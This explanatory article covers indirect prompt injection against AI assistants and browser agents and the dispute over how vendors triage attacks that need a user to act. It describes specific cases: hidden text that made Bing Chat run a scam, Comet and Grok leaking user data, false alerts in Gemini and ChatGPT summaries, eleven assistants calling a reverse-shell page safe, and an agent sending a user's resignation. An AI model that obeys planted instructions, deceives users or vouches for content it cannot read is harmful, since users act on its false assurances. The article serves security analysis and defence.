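# Hidden instructions in web pages read by AI assistants, and the dispute over attacks that still need a user to act

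## How a web page can mislead an assistant that reads it

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its developer or user did not give. Security researchers call it indirect when the text is in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email, so it reaches the model without the attacker using the chat. Chatbots and browsers now come with assistants that open web pages, summarise them and answer questions about whether they look trustworthy. Anyone who can add text to a page can therefore expose the model to it.

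Much of the harm that researchers have demonstrated occurs when the assistant gives a misleading answer and the user acts on it by clicking a link, calling a number or running a command. These user-dependent attacks require no break-in to the user's computer. Some vendors (the companies that make the assistants) regard them as deception of the user and close the reports on that ground, while many researchers, and sometimes a rival vendor, call the same behaviour a vulnerability in the product. Much of the disagreement depends on how an assistant reads a page.

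### From the page to the answer

A user might ask an assistant to summarise a page or check whether it is safe. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the feature that lets its Claude models read web pages, describes the usual sequence. The model decides from the request whether to fetch anything, Anthropic's servers retrieve the full text of the page and add it to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer. An average page is about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments in which a model takes in text. An assistant built into a browser can start from the page that is already open. Google's Gemini in Chrome, for example, works from the content of the user's current tab, and the user can add up to ten more tabs.

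The model usually receives the text of a web page rather than the page as displayed. A page arrives as an HTML document with style rules that set the colour, size and position of everything in it. A browser applies those rules to display the page, but a text extractor generally ignores them, so the model also receives words that the rules make invisible to a person.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six planted instructions for AI readers. Two were lost during extraction, and the other four reached the model as ordinary text, just as the collection days did. A person looking at the page saw a price of £52 a year, while the model also received, a few lines below the price, a request to say that the service was free. The attack failed. Saxton asked the question in three ways, and each time the system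 gave the right price and listed the four instructions as untrusted. The test is good evidence of how hidden text reaches a model, but it is only a single encouraging result about how the model then responds.

Pages like this also exist outside experiments. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found that about 70% of the planted instructions were in parts of the page that a browser never displays. They also found that models followed such instructions more often when given plain text than when some of the page's structure was kept, which means that extracting the text removes clues that would have helped the models.

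### Why the model has no firm marker

The model receives the extracted text in one long input with the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. Developers label each part as coming from the developer, the user or a tool such as the page fetcher, and they train models to give text from tools no authority, but a model can still override any of these labels.

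A language model does not separate instructions from data. It takes all the text so far and predicts the next token. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that this is why the usual comparison with SQL injection is misleading. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can send a database its commands and its data separately, and the database engine can then never interpret the data as a command.

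Experimental evidence suggests that models rely little on the labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using identical web text wrapped in different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran one classifier over a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The score therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the text. That conversation ran on one fairly small open model, but the pattern held in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about the source of the text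 to 70% where it measured the most.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the limit in mathematical form. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers with a single lookup, so the word "write" gets the same numbers in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's web page. Now take any internal representation, and suppose an observer has to guess from it alone whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate that any observer can achieve is

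P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations lie. It is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Error-free sorting therefore requires no overlap at all, and a shared vocabulary guarantees some overlap in the initial lookup.

The result is limited in three ways. Pant and colleagues assume without proving that the overlap exists for representations deeper in the network, which also reflect context. They conclude that no defence inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect protection, but they do not establish how often a good one fails. The security property they define covers decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool, but not slanted summaries, which matter most in attacks that need a user to act.

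### Hidden instructions and hidden dangers

The text extracted from a web page can include something that a person viewing the page doesn't see, or omit something that the person does see.

A hidden instruction is text that reaches the model but that a person looking at the page does not see. In a well-known, harmless example, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added a line in white text to an online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. According to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), a biography that GPT-4 later generated said Narayanan had received several awards "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". If the hidden text contained a fraudster's message instead, the assistant would repeat it as its own, and the user would receive it from a source they chose to consult.

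A page can also show the person harmful directions while the text that reaches the model is harmless or meaningless. If the person asks about the page's safety, the assistant judges the text it received and says the page is safe. The security company LayerX produced this effect with a custom font and described the method as a form of prompt injection. The person and the model can also see different text without an attacker. For example, Anthropic's fetch tool does not support pages that scripts assemble in the browser, so a visitor may read material that the model never receives.

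Researchers report both hidden instructions and hidden dangers as prompt injection, but only hidden instructions fit the term in its strict sense. A page with a hidden danger doesn't give the model any orders. The model does what the user asked but relies on the wrong evidence, much as a virus scanner might pass an infected file because it opened the wrong part of it. Even a model that ignored every command in every web page would still call the page safe, because the fault lies in what the product gives the model to read. Prompt injection is hard to prevent because there is no boundary between instructions and data, but that doesn't cause this failure.

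### Reading and acting

How much an attacker gains from either trick depends on what the assistant can do. A page-reading assistant only answers in text, while a browser agent can also click, type, log in or send data on the user's behalf. The same product can include both. Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* describes a side panel that summarises pages and answers questions, and a feature called auto browse that carries out tasks on websites.

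An attacker can use a web page to get a false sentence into a page-reading assistant's answer, but then has to wait for the user to act on it, and that last step causes the damage. A user who reads the answer and closes the tab may leave with a false belief, but no money or data has moved.

An attack on a browser agent may need nothing from the user beyond an ordinary request. Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated this on Perplexity's browser, Comet, in *Agentic Browser Security*, published in August 2025 by the rival browser company Brave. The user opened a Reddit thread and clicked the button to summarise it. A comment in the thread contained hidden instructions. Without any further action from the user, Comet followed them, collected the user's email address and a one-time login code, and posted both as a reply, which gave the attacker enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. Any page-reading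 assistant might receive the same request, so browser agents have to be distinguished from other assistants by what the software can do rather than by what the user intended.

Vendors have responded by restoring a human step. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that the agent aims to ask for confirmation before it sends messages or submits forms, and may leave the final stage of a payment to the user. It also warns of instructions "hidden from you but visible to the AI agent", and makes the user responsible for what the agent does. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* tells users to review the details before they confirm an action. A user's click can therefore complete an attack on a page-reading assistant or stop an attack on an agent. In both cases, how well the click protects the user depends on whether they have accurate information when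 clicking.

Reading a web page also involves a small action, because fetching it sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the web address can carry data. For that reason, Anthropic does not let Claude compose addresses itself. Claude's fetch tool opens only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results, and the company warns that some risk remains.

### Four terms in the dispute

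Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something harmful. For example, a caller might claim to be from a bank's fraud department and ask for a login code. OpenAI extends the term to machines by describing prompt injection as social engineering aimed at conversational AI. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom callers try to talk into undeserved refunds. In this usage the model is deceived, but when a vendor closes a report as social engineering, the deceived party is the user. A hidden instruction can deceive the model first and then the user, so we can't tell from the label alone which deception the product should have prevented.

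A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that lets an attacker break a protection the product should give. A front-door lock that opens to any key of the same make has a vulnerability, but a lock is not flawed just because the owner lets in a burglar dressed as a meter reader. Everyone agrees that a browser should stop one website from reading another's data. It is much less clear what protection an assistant should give when a user asks it "is this page safe?", and the dispute is partly about what counts as a vulnerability.

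In triage, a vendor accepts or rejects incoming reports and ranks them by severity.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards and that someone has decided to accept. A driver with good brakes and a fastened seat belt still accepts some risk of crashing. But the driver accepts a risk to themselves, whereas a vendor that closes a report accepts one that falls mainly on its users. A vulnerability can also be a residual risk, and David C describes prompt injection as both a class of vulnerability and a residual risk that no product can fully remove. OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", as quoted in Fortune (2025). This still leaves open whether the risk described in a particular report can be removed.

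### The Bing Chat demonstration of 2023

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). Five months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker steers a model through material the model retrieved. The researchers showed this first on mock applications and then on Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which could read the page open in the Edge browser if the user allowed it.

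The demonstration page hid text by setting its font size to zero. According to Greshake's site, such a page "silently turns Bing Chat into a Social Engineer". In one session, a tester posed as a journalist and asked about the weather. The chatbot made small talk, got a name, and then pressed the tester to follow a link to an exclusive community, using an access code supposedly generated from that name. The hidden instructions were only to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and the chatbot added the flattery and the appeal to exclusivity itself. In another test, described by MIT Technology Review, the chatbot posed as a Microsoft employee offering discounted products and tried to get the user's card details. Both frauds would have required the user to click or type something.

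Bing Chat was then a preview running on GPT-4, so its behaviour is not a measure of current products. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models had become less vulnerable to bare commands planted in a page, and that attackers had turned to messages with a plausible pretext. But the reactions in 2023 already pointed to both the chatbot's design and the user's caution. Willison, in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, called it "a huge recipe for trouble" to have chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources, which puts the fault in the design. Microsoft said in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* that it was taking action to protect customers, and encouraged them to be careful about giving out sensitive personal information.

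## What researchers reported and what the vendors answered

The 2023 Bing Chat page contained instructions that the assistant could read but the person could not see. In December 2025 LayerX tested eleven assistants on the reverse case, a page whose danger was visible only to the person. The company sent its findings to the vendors that month and published them in March 2026. One vendor closed the report the same day it received it, and another fixed the problem.

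### A page that eleven assistants called safe

The test page looked like a fan site for the video game *BioShock*. It invited visitors, in large green letters, to find an "easter egg" (a hidden extra). To see it, they had to open a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer, and enter a short command. The command would have opened a reverse shell, which connects the user's computer to the attacker's and runs whatever the attacker sends.

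The page used a custom font that displayed its characters as other characters, so the assistants received different text from what the person saw. In place of the directions, they received gibberish that resembled encoded data. The rest of the text they received was *BioShock* fan fiction, which the person could not see. According to LayerX, the assistants treated the gibberish as noise and judged the page by the fan fiction.

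In the scenario, a user doubts the invitation and asks an assistant whether the directions are safe to follow. LayerX tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All eleven told the user that the page posed no security concern, and in many cases they encouraged the user to go ahead. None found the trick, even when the researchers wrote prompts specifically to lead them to it.

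The assistants had some reason for doubt, because part of the text made no sense. A more careful assistant could have replied that it could not read one block and so could not vouch for the page. None did, which suggests that overconfidence contributed to the failure, along with the missing text.

The result applies to assistants that fetch a page's text without displaying the page. An assistant working from a screenshot would at least have received the green letters as input. LayerX also reports one overall outcome rather than a success rate. The experiment is good evidence that these products gave false assurances in December 2025, but it didn't test how many users would then have typed the command.

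A victim would have had to type the command by hand, because copying text from a web page picks up the underlying characters, which here were gibberish. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) compares the trick to ClickFix, an established type of fraud in which criminals get people to infect their own devices. It advises users to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of asking about the page. On this page the advice would work indirectly, because the user would see gibberish and know that something was wrong.

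LayerX itself calls the method a "presentation-layer social engineering technique" and says that it exploits no bug in the browser. It places the vulnerability in "tools that assume DOM text fully represents the user-visible meaning" (the DOM is the browser's internal copy of the page's text and structure). LayerX and the vendors therefore agree that the attack works by deceiving a person, but disagree about whether the assistant is still at fault.

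### The answers on record

LayerX sent the report to Perplexity and the maker of Dia on 14 December 2025, and to Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI two days later. Five of the seven had closed it by 17 December.

Anthropic closed the report the day it arrived. It cited two exclusions in the published rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for qualifying reports. The exclusions were social engineering and "content issues", Anthropic's label for bad model output that it handles outside its security process.

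The Browser Company, which makes Dia, closed the report on 16 December because its rules cover a prompt injection only if the assistant automatically leaks data or takes unauthorised actions. OpenAI did the same the next day, saying that the submission lacked the required impact and that its programme excluded issues of this kind.

xAI also answered on 17 December, but its reply was closer to a redirection. It said that "model issues" fell outside the bounty programme and should go to a separate address. LayerX records no further exchange.

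In the wording LayerX quotes, none of these four companies disputes that its assistant gave a wrong answer. They were deciding whether a bounty programme covers the problem, and a company could decide that it doesn't while still thinking that the problem is real and that somebody else in the company should deal with it.

Of the five vendors, only Perplexity argued the point at length. On 17 December it called the behaviour "a known limitation of large language models" and compared the victim to a user "reading bad advice on any website and choosing to follow it". It added that no code had run on its servers and that nobody had gained unauthorised access to user data or bypassed a login.

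All of that is true, but Perplexity's description of the attack is slightly inaccurate. Perplexity referred to commands suggested by an AI system, but in the test the page supplied the commands and the assistant vouched for them. The comparison with bad advice also omits that the user already distrusted the website and had asked the assistant for a second opinion. The "known limitation" is at least partly a limitation of the product rather than the model.

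Google took longer and changed its position. It accepted the report on 17 December and gave it priority P2, which LayerX describes as "High". On 27 January 2026 it lowered the priority and closed the report, saying it had found no attack scenario that would significantly harm users and that the one described was "overly reliant on social engineering". It invited the researchers to send a scenario with more impact if it had missed one. LayerX suggests that Google may have closed the case because a fix would take too much effort, but offers no evidence.

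Microsoft accepted the report on 17 December and opened a case at its Security Response Center. It asked for the full 90 days before publication, which ended on 16 March 2026. LayerX says Microsoft is the only vendor to have fully addressed the issue, but doesn't explain what Microsoft changed or when.

The published record has no answers from the makers of Fellou, Genspark, Leo and Sigma. Leo belongs to Brave, whose researchers had exposed the Reddit attack on Perplexity's Comet four months earlier, so it would be especially useful to know whether Brave regards Leo's failure in this test as a vulnerability.

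### How much rests on LayerX's word

LayerX is the only original source for all seven answers and for Microsoft's fix. Malwarebytes repeats LayerX's account of the answers, and no vendor appears to have published its own statement about the font report.

LayerX also benefits commercially when the protection built into AI browsers looks weak. TechIntelPro's *LayerX Pioneers Enterprise Security for Perplexity's Comet AI Browser* describes a LayerX security product that works with Comet and Dia, two of the products whose makers rejected the report, and puts LayerX's customers at more than 500 businesses.

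This is a reason to be more careful with LayerX's interpretation than with its quotations. The quotations are specific and dated, a vendor could easily deny them if they were false, and they include Perplexity's objections to the report in full sentences. LayerX is less precise in its summary, where it says every vendor except Microsoft called the attack out of scope. Its dated entries show that Google first accepted the report and later closed it for lack of significant harm.

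SC Media also lists Google among the vendors that called the risk "out of scope". That differs from Google's answer, under which a better attack scenario could reopen the case. A programme rejects an out-of-scope report however well the researcher documents it.

### Two earlier reports about Gemini

Google had already dealt with similar reports in 2025. The first came through 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025), published on 10 July, described an email containing a hidden instruction.

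The user opens the email and clicks "Summarize this email". Gemini's summary includes a warning that the user's Gmail password has been compromised, with a phone number to call. Since the warning appears only in the summary, it looks as though Google wrote it. The user is harmed only if they call the number and give the attacker a password or something else of value.

0DIN rated the social impact as moderate, reasoning that an attacker could reach many people through bulk spam but would still need each of them to act. Figueroa added that researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and that the technique still worked after Google published countermeasures.

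In this case Google commented publicly, telling Kovacs in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* that it had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in attacks. It said it had deployed "numerous strong defenses", including safeguards against misleading responses, and was strengthening them by training its models on simulated attacks. Google did not dismiss the report as social engineering, but it also did not announce a fix for this trick, so it is unclear from the statement whether the same email would still have worked a month later.

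Google more plainly refused to fix the problem in the second report. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail who also publishes as vict0ni, found that Gemini would read instructions written in characters that don't appear on a screen, a technique usually called ASCII smuggling. These characters are invisible whatever their size or colour. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* instead describes white text in a font of size zero, which was the method used in the July email.

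In tests using calendar invitations, a user saw an event titled "Meeting", while Gemini read the title as "Meeting. It is optional." vict0ni could also replace the description, the meeting link and the organiser's details, and one test invitation named Barack Obama as the sender. Gemini could read the invitation before the user accepted it. But users would normally come to harm only if they heard about the event from Gemini and then acted on the false details, for example by opening the link.

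Cybersecurity News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* also describes a hidden line in a product review that leads an assistant to recommend a fraudulent shop in its summary of the reviews. FireTail reported the flaw to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google answered "no action".

BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". The second reason is more substantial because it is a prediction about what a fix would achieve. An attacker who can no longer use invisible characters might switch to white text, leaving the user no safer.

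In FireTail's tests, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude nevertheless resisted the attack, apparently by removing the characters before the model could use them, while Grok, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini were vulnerable. Removing the characters is evidently practical for a large vendor, but the tests did not measure whether it reduces fraud.

Gemini was still vulnerable to a closely related trick some months later. FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) reports a January test of instructions hidden inside an emoji. The instructions worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant.

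The OECD's public register of AI harms also covers the calendar and review findings. Its entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), classifies the case as an "AI incident". But the entry's reasoning is labelled as AI-generated, so the classification adds little to either side of the dispute.

### Instructions in the web address

Two more reports from 2025 concern instructions in a page's address rather than in its text. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), published by the network-security company Cato Networks on 25 November, describes instructions placed after the # sign in the address. Browsers never send that part to the website, but some pass it to their assistants. The attacker can therefore use a genuine website without altering it.

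A user might click such a link, arrive at their real bank's page and ask the assistant about new services. The answer then includes the attacker's support number or login link. Simonovich tested this on demonstration sites with Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome, and false text appeared in all three. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a planted link, and Chrome often turned such links into Google searches, which made the attack less direct.

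Other scenarios included false stock-market news, an altered medicine dose and instructions for installing malware. All of these required the user to believe the answer and act on it. Another scenario, which worked only in Comet, did not. When the user asked an ordinary question about a loan, Comet sent personal data to an address the attacker controlled, without notifying the user.

The same prompts failed against Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas browser. Both companies rejected the font report a few weeks later, but their assistants had also resisted FireTail's invisible characters. A vendor's rejection of one report is therefore a poor guide to how well its products resist other attacks.

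Cato's dated record of the three vendors' answers shows how much a first answer can change:

- **Perplexity** received the report on 30 July 2025. Its bounty platform, Bugcrowd, closed the case on 19 August as "Not Applicable", having identified no security impact, and reopened it two days later when Simonovich supplied more scenarios. On 10 October Perplexity admitted that it had mishandled the report and ranked it P1, or critical. It applied the final fix on 18 November.
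- **Microsoft** received the report on 20 August, confirmed the issue on 12 September and reported a fix on 27 October.
- **Google** received it on 23 August, and an engineer reproduced the behaviour within two days. The Chrome programme gave it a low severity and did not treat it as a vulnerability. On 3 October a second programme, which covers abuse of Google's products, marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". It remained unresolved when Cato published.

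SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same three outcomes on the day of publication. Microsoft also gave Cato a statement to print, saying that the issue "has been fully resolved" and that the company had looked for similar variants and dealt with those too. Google's label is harder to interpret. Presumably Google intends the assistant to receive the full address, not to give out a fraudster's phone number.

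LayerX had a similar experience with Perplexity over an attack it named CometJacking. When the user clicks a link whose address contains a request to the assistant, Comet treats the request as the user's own. It searches its memory and connected services, such as Gmail and the calendar, and sends what it finds to the attacker. LayerX obtained emails and calendar invitations this way in its tests.

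CometJacking requires a click, but this comes before the assistant has done anything. Afterwards the user has no answer to assess and no decision to make, so the attack does not depend on the user in the way the one in the font report does. LayerX reported the flaw on 27 August 2025, and Perplexity still dismissed it at first, replying that it could not identify any security impact and marking the report "Not Applicable".

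LayerX made its findings public in October, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025). Valasys Media mentions a later patch but is a weak source for this.

Within about a week, Perplexity rejected two reports of data theft from Comet as having no security impact, and it later completely reversed one of those decisions. This is some reason to doubt that a quick rejection reflects a considered judgement about risk. Triage staff handle many reports and may misjudge one if the researcher describes the consequences badly. Some of the December rejections of the font report might be mistakes of this kind, but Perplexity's answer to that report was much more detailed, and the attack involved no data theft that staff could have overlooked.

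### False alerts in ChatGPT's page summaries

*ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso on 29 May 2026, returned to instructions in the page itself. The attacker adds a few lines to a web page, such as the description of a software project on GitHub. A visitor using Firefox chooses the menu option to summarise the page with ChatGPT. ChatGPT produces a real summary, followed by a link to click and a notice that a new device has been added to the user's account.

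Permiso got the same result with an ordinary web page it hosted itself, so the result did not depend on GitHub. It also stressed that Firefox was not at fault, because the browser only passed the page to ChatGPT. In another version, the answer contained a QR code. A user who scans it moves to a phone, where the desktop browser's warnings about suspicious addresses no longer help.

The phishing works only if the user clicks or scans and then trusts the site that opens. The report also described a smaller harm that required only the user's request for a summary. ChatGPT automatically loaded images from addresses supplied by the page, which gave the images' host the user's IP address, some browser details and the time the answer appeared. An attacker could use this information to confirm that a particular person had read a particular page. A vendor could reasonably have responded differently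 to the phishing and the leak.

OpenAI's answers do not clearly take a position on either part. Permiso first reported the issue on 29 April. In the report's title, it also claimed cross-site scripting, a more serious flaw in which an attacker's code runs inside a trusted website. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May and dropped the scripting claim from the title. OpenAI classified this version as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report.

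"Duplicate" means that somebody else had already reported the problem to OpenAI, but it does not indicate what OpenAI decided about that earlier report. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* says that Permiso asked for further discussion of the impact before publishing. Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment but had no response at publication.

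This case has better outside confirmation than the font report. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that the technology news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published. Two days later, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded from the disclosure timeline that OpenAI had apparently not fixed it.

### Cases since July 2026

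Most of the cases that drew attention in the following months involved more direct attacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, and another poisoned an agent's memory, the information it stores for later use.

On 20 August, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) described an attack that made Grok give away users' chats and other personal data. xAI had known about the attack since June, and it still worked when the article was published. Earlier the same week, other researchers had extracted a password from a user's inbox through Microsoft 365 Copilot.

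The Grok attack took the data itself, so the vendor could hardly have closed the report by saying that a user had believed a false answer. The report still stayed open for roughly two months. An unfixed flaw is therefore not enough to show that a vendor blames the user. Where the vendor has given no reason, as with OpenAI and the ChatGPT summaries, slowness explains the lack of a fix as well as a belief that the user is responsible.

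### Different answers to the same report

HashJack and the font report are the two cases with responses on record from several vendors. In both cases, Microsoft fixed the problem and Google closed the report without a fix.

HashJack gives the fairer comparison between Microsoft and Google. Comet leaked data without the user's help, which explains Perplexity's critical rating. In Copilot and Gemini, the attacker could only place false text and links in an answer, and both browsers put some obstacle between the user and the planted link. Microsoft still treated this as something to fix, while Google called it intended behaviour.

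The severity of the attack can't explain that difference. The work needed for a fix might, because the two products are built differently and neither company has published what a repair would involve. Company policy might also explain it, as Google's replies to FireTail and LayerX suggest, since both centred on social engineering. But Google also spoke of strengthening its defences when the July email case became public, so these replies don't show that it leaves every attack of this kind alone.

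The table lists the user-dependent cases together with CometJacking, which needs only an initial click.

| Case | Finder and date of report | What the user has to do | Vendors' answers | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in Gemini email summaries | 0DIN, published by Figueroa in July 2025 | Ask for a summary, then call a number | Google: defences in place and being strengthened | No specific fix announced in Google's July 2025 statement |
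| HashJack | Simonovich, July and August 2025 | Open a link, ask a question, then act on the answer; in Comet, data theft needed no final step | **Microsoft:** fixed. **Perplexity:** "Not Applicable", later critical and fixed. **Google:** "Won't Fix" | Unresolved in Gemini on 25 November 2025 |
| CometJacking | LayerX, August 2025 | Click a link | Perplexity: "Not Applicable" | Later patch, according to Valasys Media |
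| Invisible characters in Gemini | FireTail, September 2025 | Ask Gemini about an event or text, then act on the answer | Google: no action, social engineering only | Related emoji trick worked in January 2026 |
| Font-rendering page | LayerX, December 2025 | Ask whether the page is safe, then type a command | **Microsoft:** accepted and fixed. **Google:** accepted, then closed. **Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, xAI and the maker of Dia:** rejected | Microsoft's is the only reported fix, as of March 2026 |
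| False alerts in ChatGPT page summaries | Permiso, April 2026 | Ask for a summary, then click a link or scan a code | OpenAI: "Not Reproducible", then "Not Applicable", then duplicate | Apparently unfixed on 31 May 2026 |

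## The view that these attacks are an acceptable residual risk

Six of the seven vendors that answered LayerX's font report closed it, most of them in a sentence or two. Their replies reflect a position that a reasonable security team could hold. On this view, the behaviour is real and undesirable, but users already live with risks of this kind, so a vendor may leave what remains of it unfixed. No vendor has set out the whole case. Perplexity came closest, and the rest has to be pieced together from other vendors' replies and from public statements by OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The case consists of five arguments, none of which depends on the others.

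### No protection of the product has failed

A page-reading assistant is usually expected to protect the user's data and account and the vendor's own computers. Perplexity pointed out that in the font test all of these were intact when the assistant finished its answer. The harm would have begun later, in a terminal window the assistant could not reach. If a vendor had to count that as a breach of its product, it is hard to see where its responsibility for users' conduct would end.

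The risk looks much less acceptable when a protection fails. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes an attack in which a researcher named Bargury hid a 300-word prompt in a document shared to the victim's Google Drive. The victim did nothing except ask ChatGPT to summarise a meeting. The hidden prompt instructed ChatGPT to search the Drive for API keys (secret codes that give programs access to a service) and send them to an outside server.

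OpenAI has since built a protection against that last step, an optional setting that restricts browsing to stored copies of pages so that no live request can carry data out (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). According to Willison (2026), the setting began to reach personal accounts, including free ones, in June. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that crafted content in ChatGPT's HTML preview could get around the restrictions and leak chat data. The flaw has now been patched. Because OpenAI had stated what the setting was for, nobody needed to debate the user's judgement to see that the bypass was a flaw.

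Triage staff can apply this clear line quickly, but it works only if the list of protections is complete. OpenAI warns in its help page *Lockdown Mode* that a prompt injection "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". The setting therefore doesn't cover accuracy, but accuracy may still be part of what the assistant is for. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI says it wants users to be able to trust its browser agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", and such a colleague would not vouch for a page if they could read only half of it.

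OWASP, a non-profit security foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, includes misinformation in its 2026 list for language-model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP defines this as false or misleading output credible enough to influence, among other things, a human decision, and that it moved the category up from ninth place to seventh. The category covers a model's ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate attacks, so its ranking doesn't measure the attacks at issue here, but it does make it harder to argue that false answers are not a security team's concern.

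### The user is in the same position as any other reader

When a forum post recommends a dangerous command, people don't report it as a flaw in the browser, because the browser is supposed to display the post. Perplexity reasoned the same way about its assistant. TechRadar summarised Google's position on invisible characters as leaving responsibility with the end user.

The argument is strongest when the assistant summarises an openly fraudulent page. If the page urges visitors to ring a certain number, an accurate summary may well include it. A vendor that promised to keep every false claim out of its summaries would have to fact-check the web.

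A useful test is whether the assistant leaves the user worse off than reading the page alone would. With the openly fraudulent page, the user sees the same number and has the same chance to doubt it either way, so Perplexity's comparison holds. With the hidden text in Gemini's email summaries, a user reading the email alone would have seen no warning and no phone number. In the font test, a user reading alone would still have had the doubts that led them to ask the assistant. In these last two cases, the assistant left the user worse off than an ordinary reader, contrary to Perplexity's comparison.

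The victim in OpenAI's analogy between prompt injection and scams is the software, so the analogy doesn't support Perplexity as much as it may seem to. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the analogy misleading. It is at least incomplete for attacks that need a user to act, because they deceive a person as well. Someone scammed by a stranger can learn to distrust strangers, but in these attacks the lie comes from a product the user chose to consult.

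### A limit of language models has no patch

Perplexity also called the behaviour a known limitation of large language models, and there is good authority that such a limitation exists. In an NCSC post of December 2025, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, wrote that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will always remain confusable to some degree, so developers can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful.

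Two weeks later, OpenAI itself said in the Atlas post that the problem may never be fully solved and that it expected to work on it for years. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts regarded the risks as "a feature not a bug". Schneier had gone further that August, writing that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks.

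If this view is right, bug bounties are poorly suited to these attacks. Bounties pay for reports of defects that an engineer can locate and remove. Once a vendor knows that a false page can mislead its assistant, it may learn very little from more examples. When OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety problems in March, it said that flaws outside the listed categories might qualify if there was a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who can show only that a false page misleads the model has no such steps to offer.

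However, even if nobody can remove this whole class of attack, it may still be possible to fix a particular one. OpenAI's Atlas post is itself mainly about fixes. The company trained a language model to attack its browser agent, rewarding the model when it succeeded. The attacking model proposes an instruction to plant, a simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions in response, and the attacking model revises the instruction several times before choosing a final version.

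In OpenAI's example, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against attacks that the search had found and released it to all Atlas users, while saying that the general problem would probably never go away.

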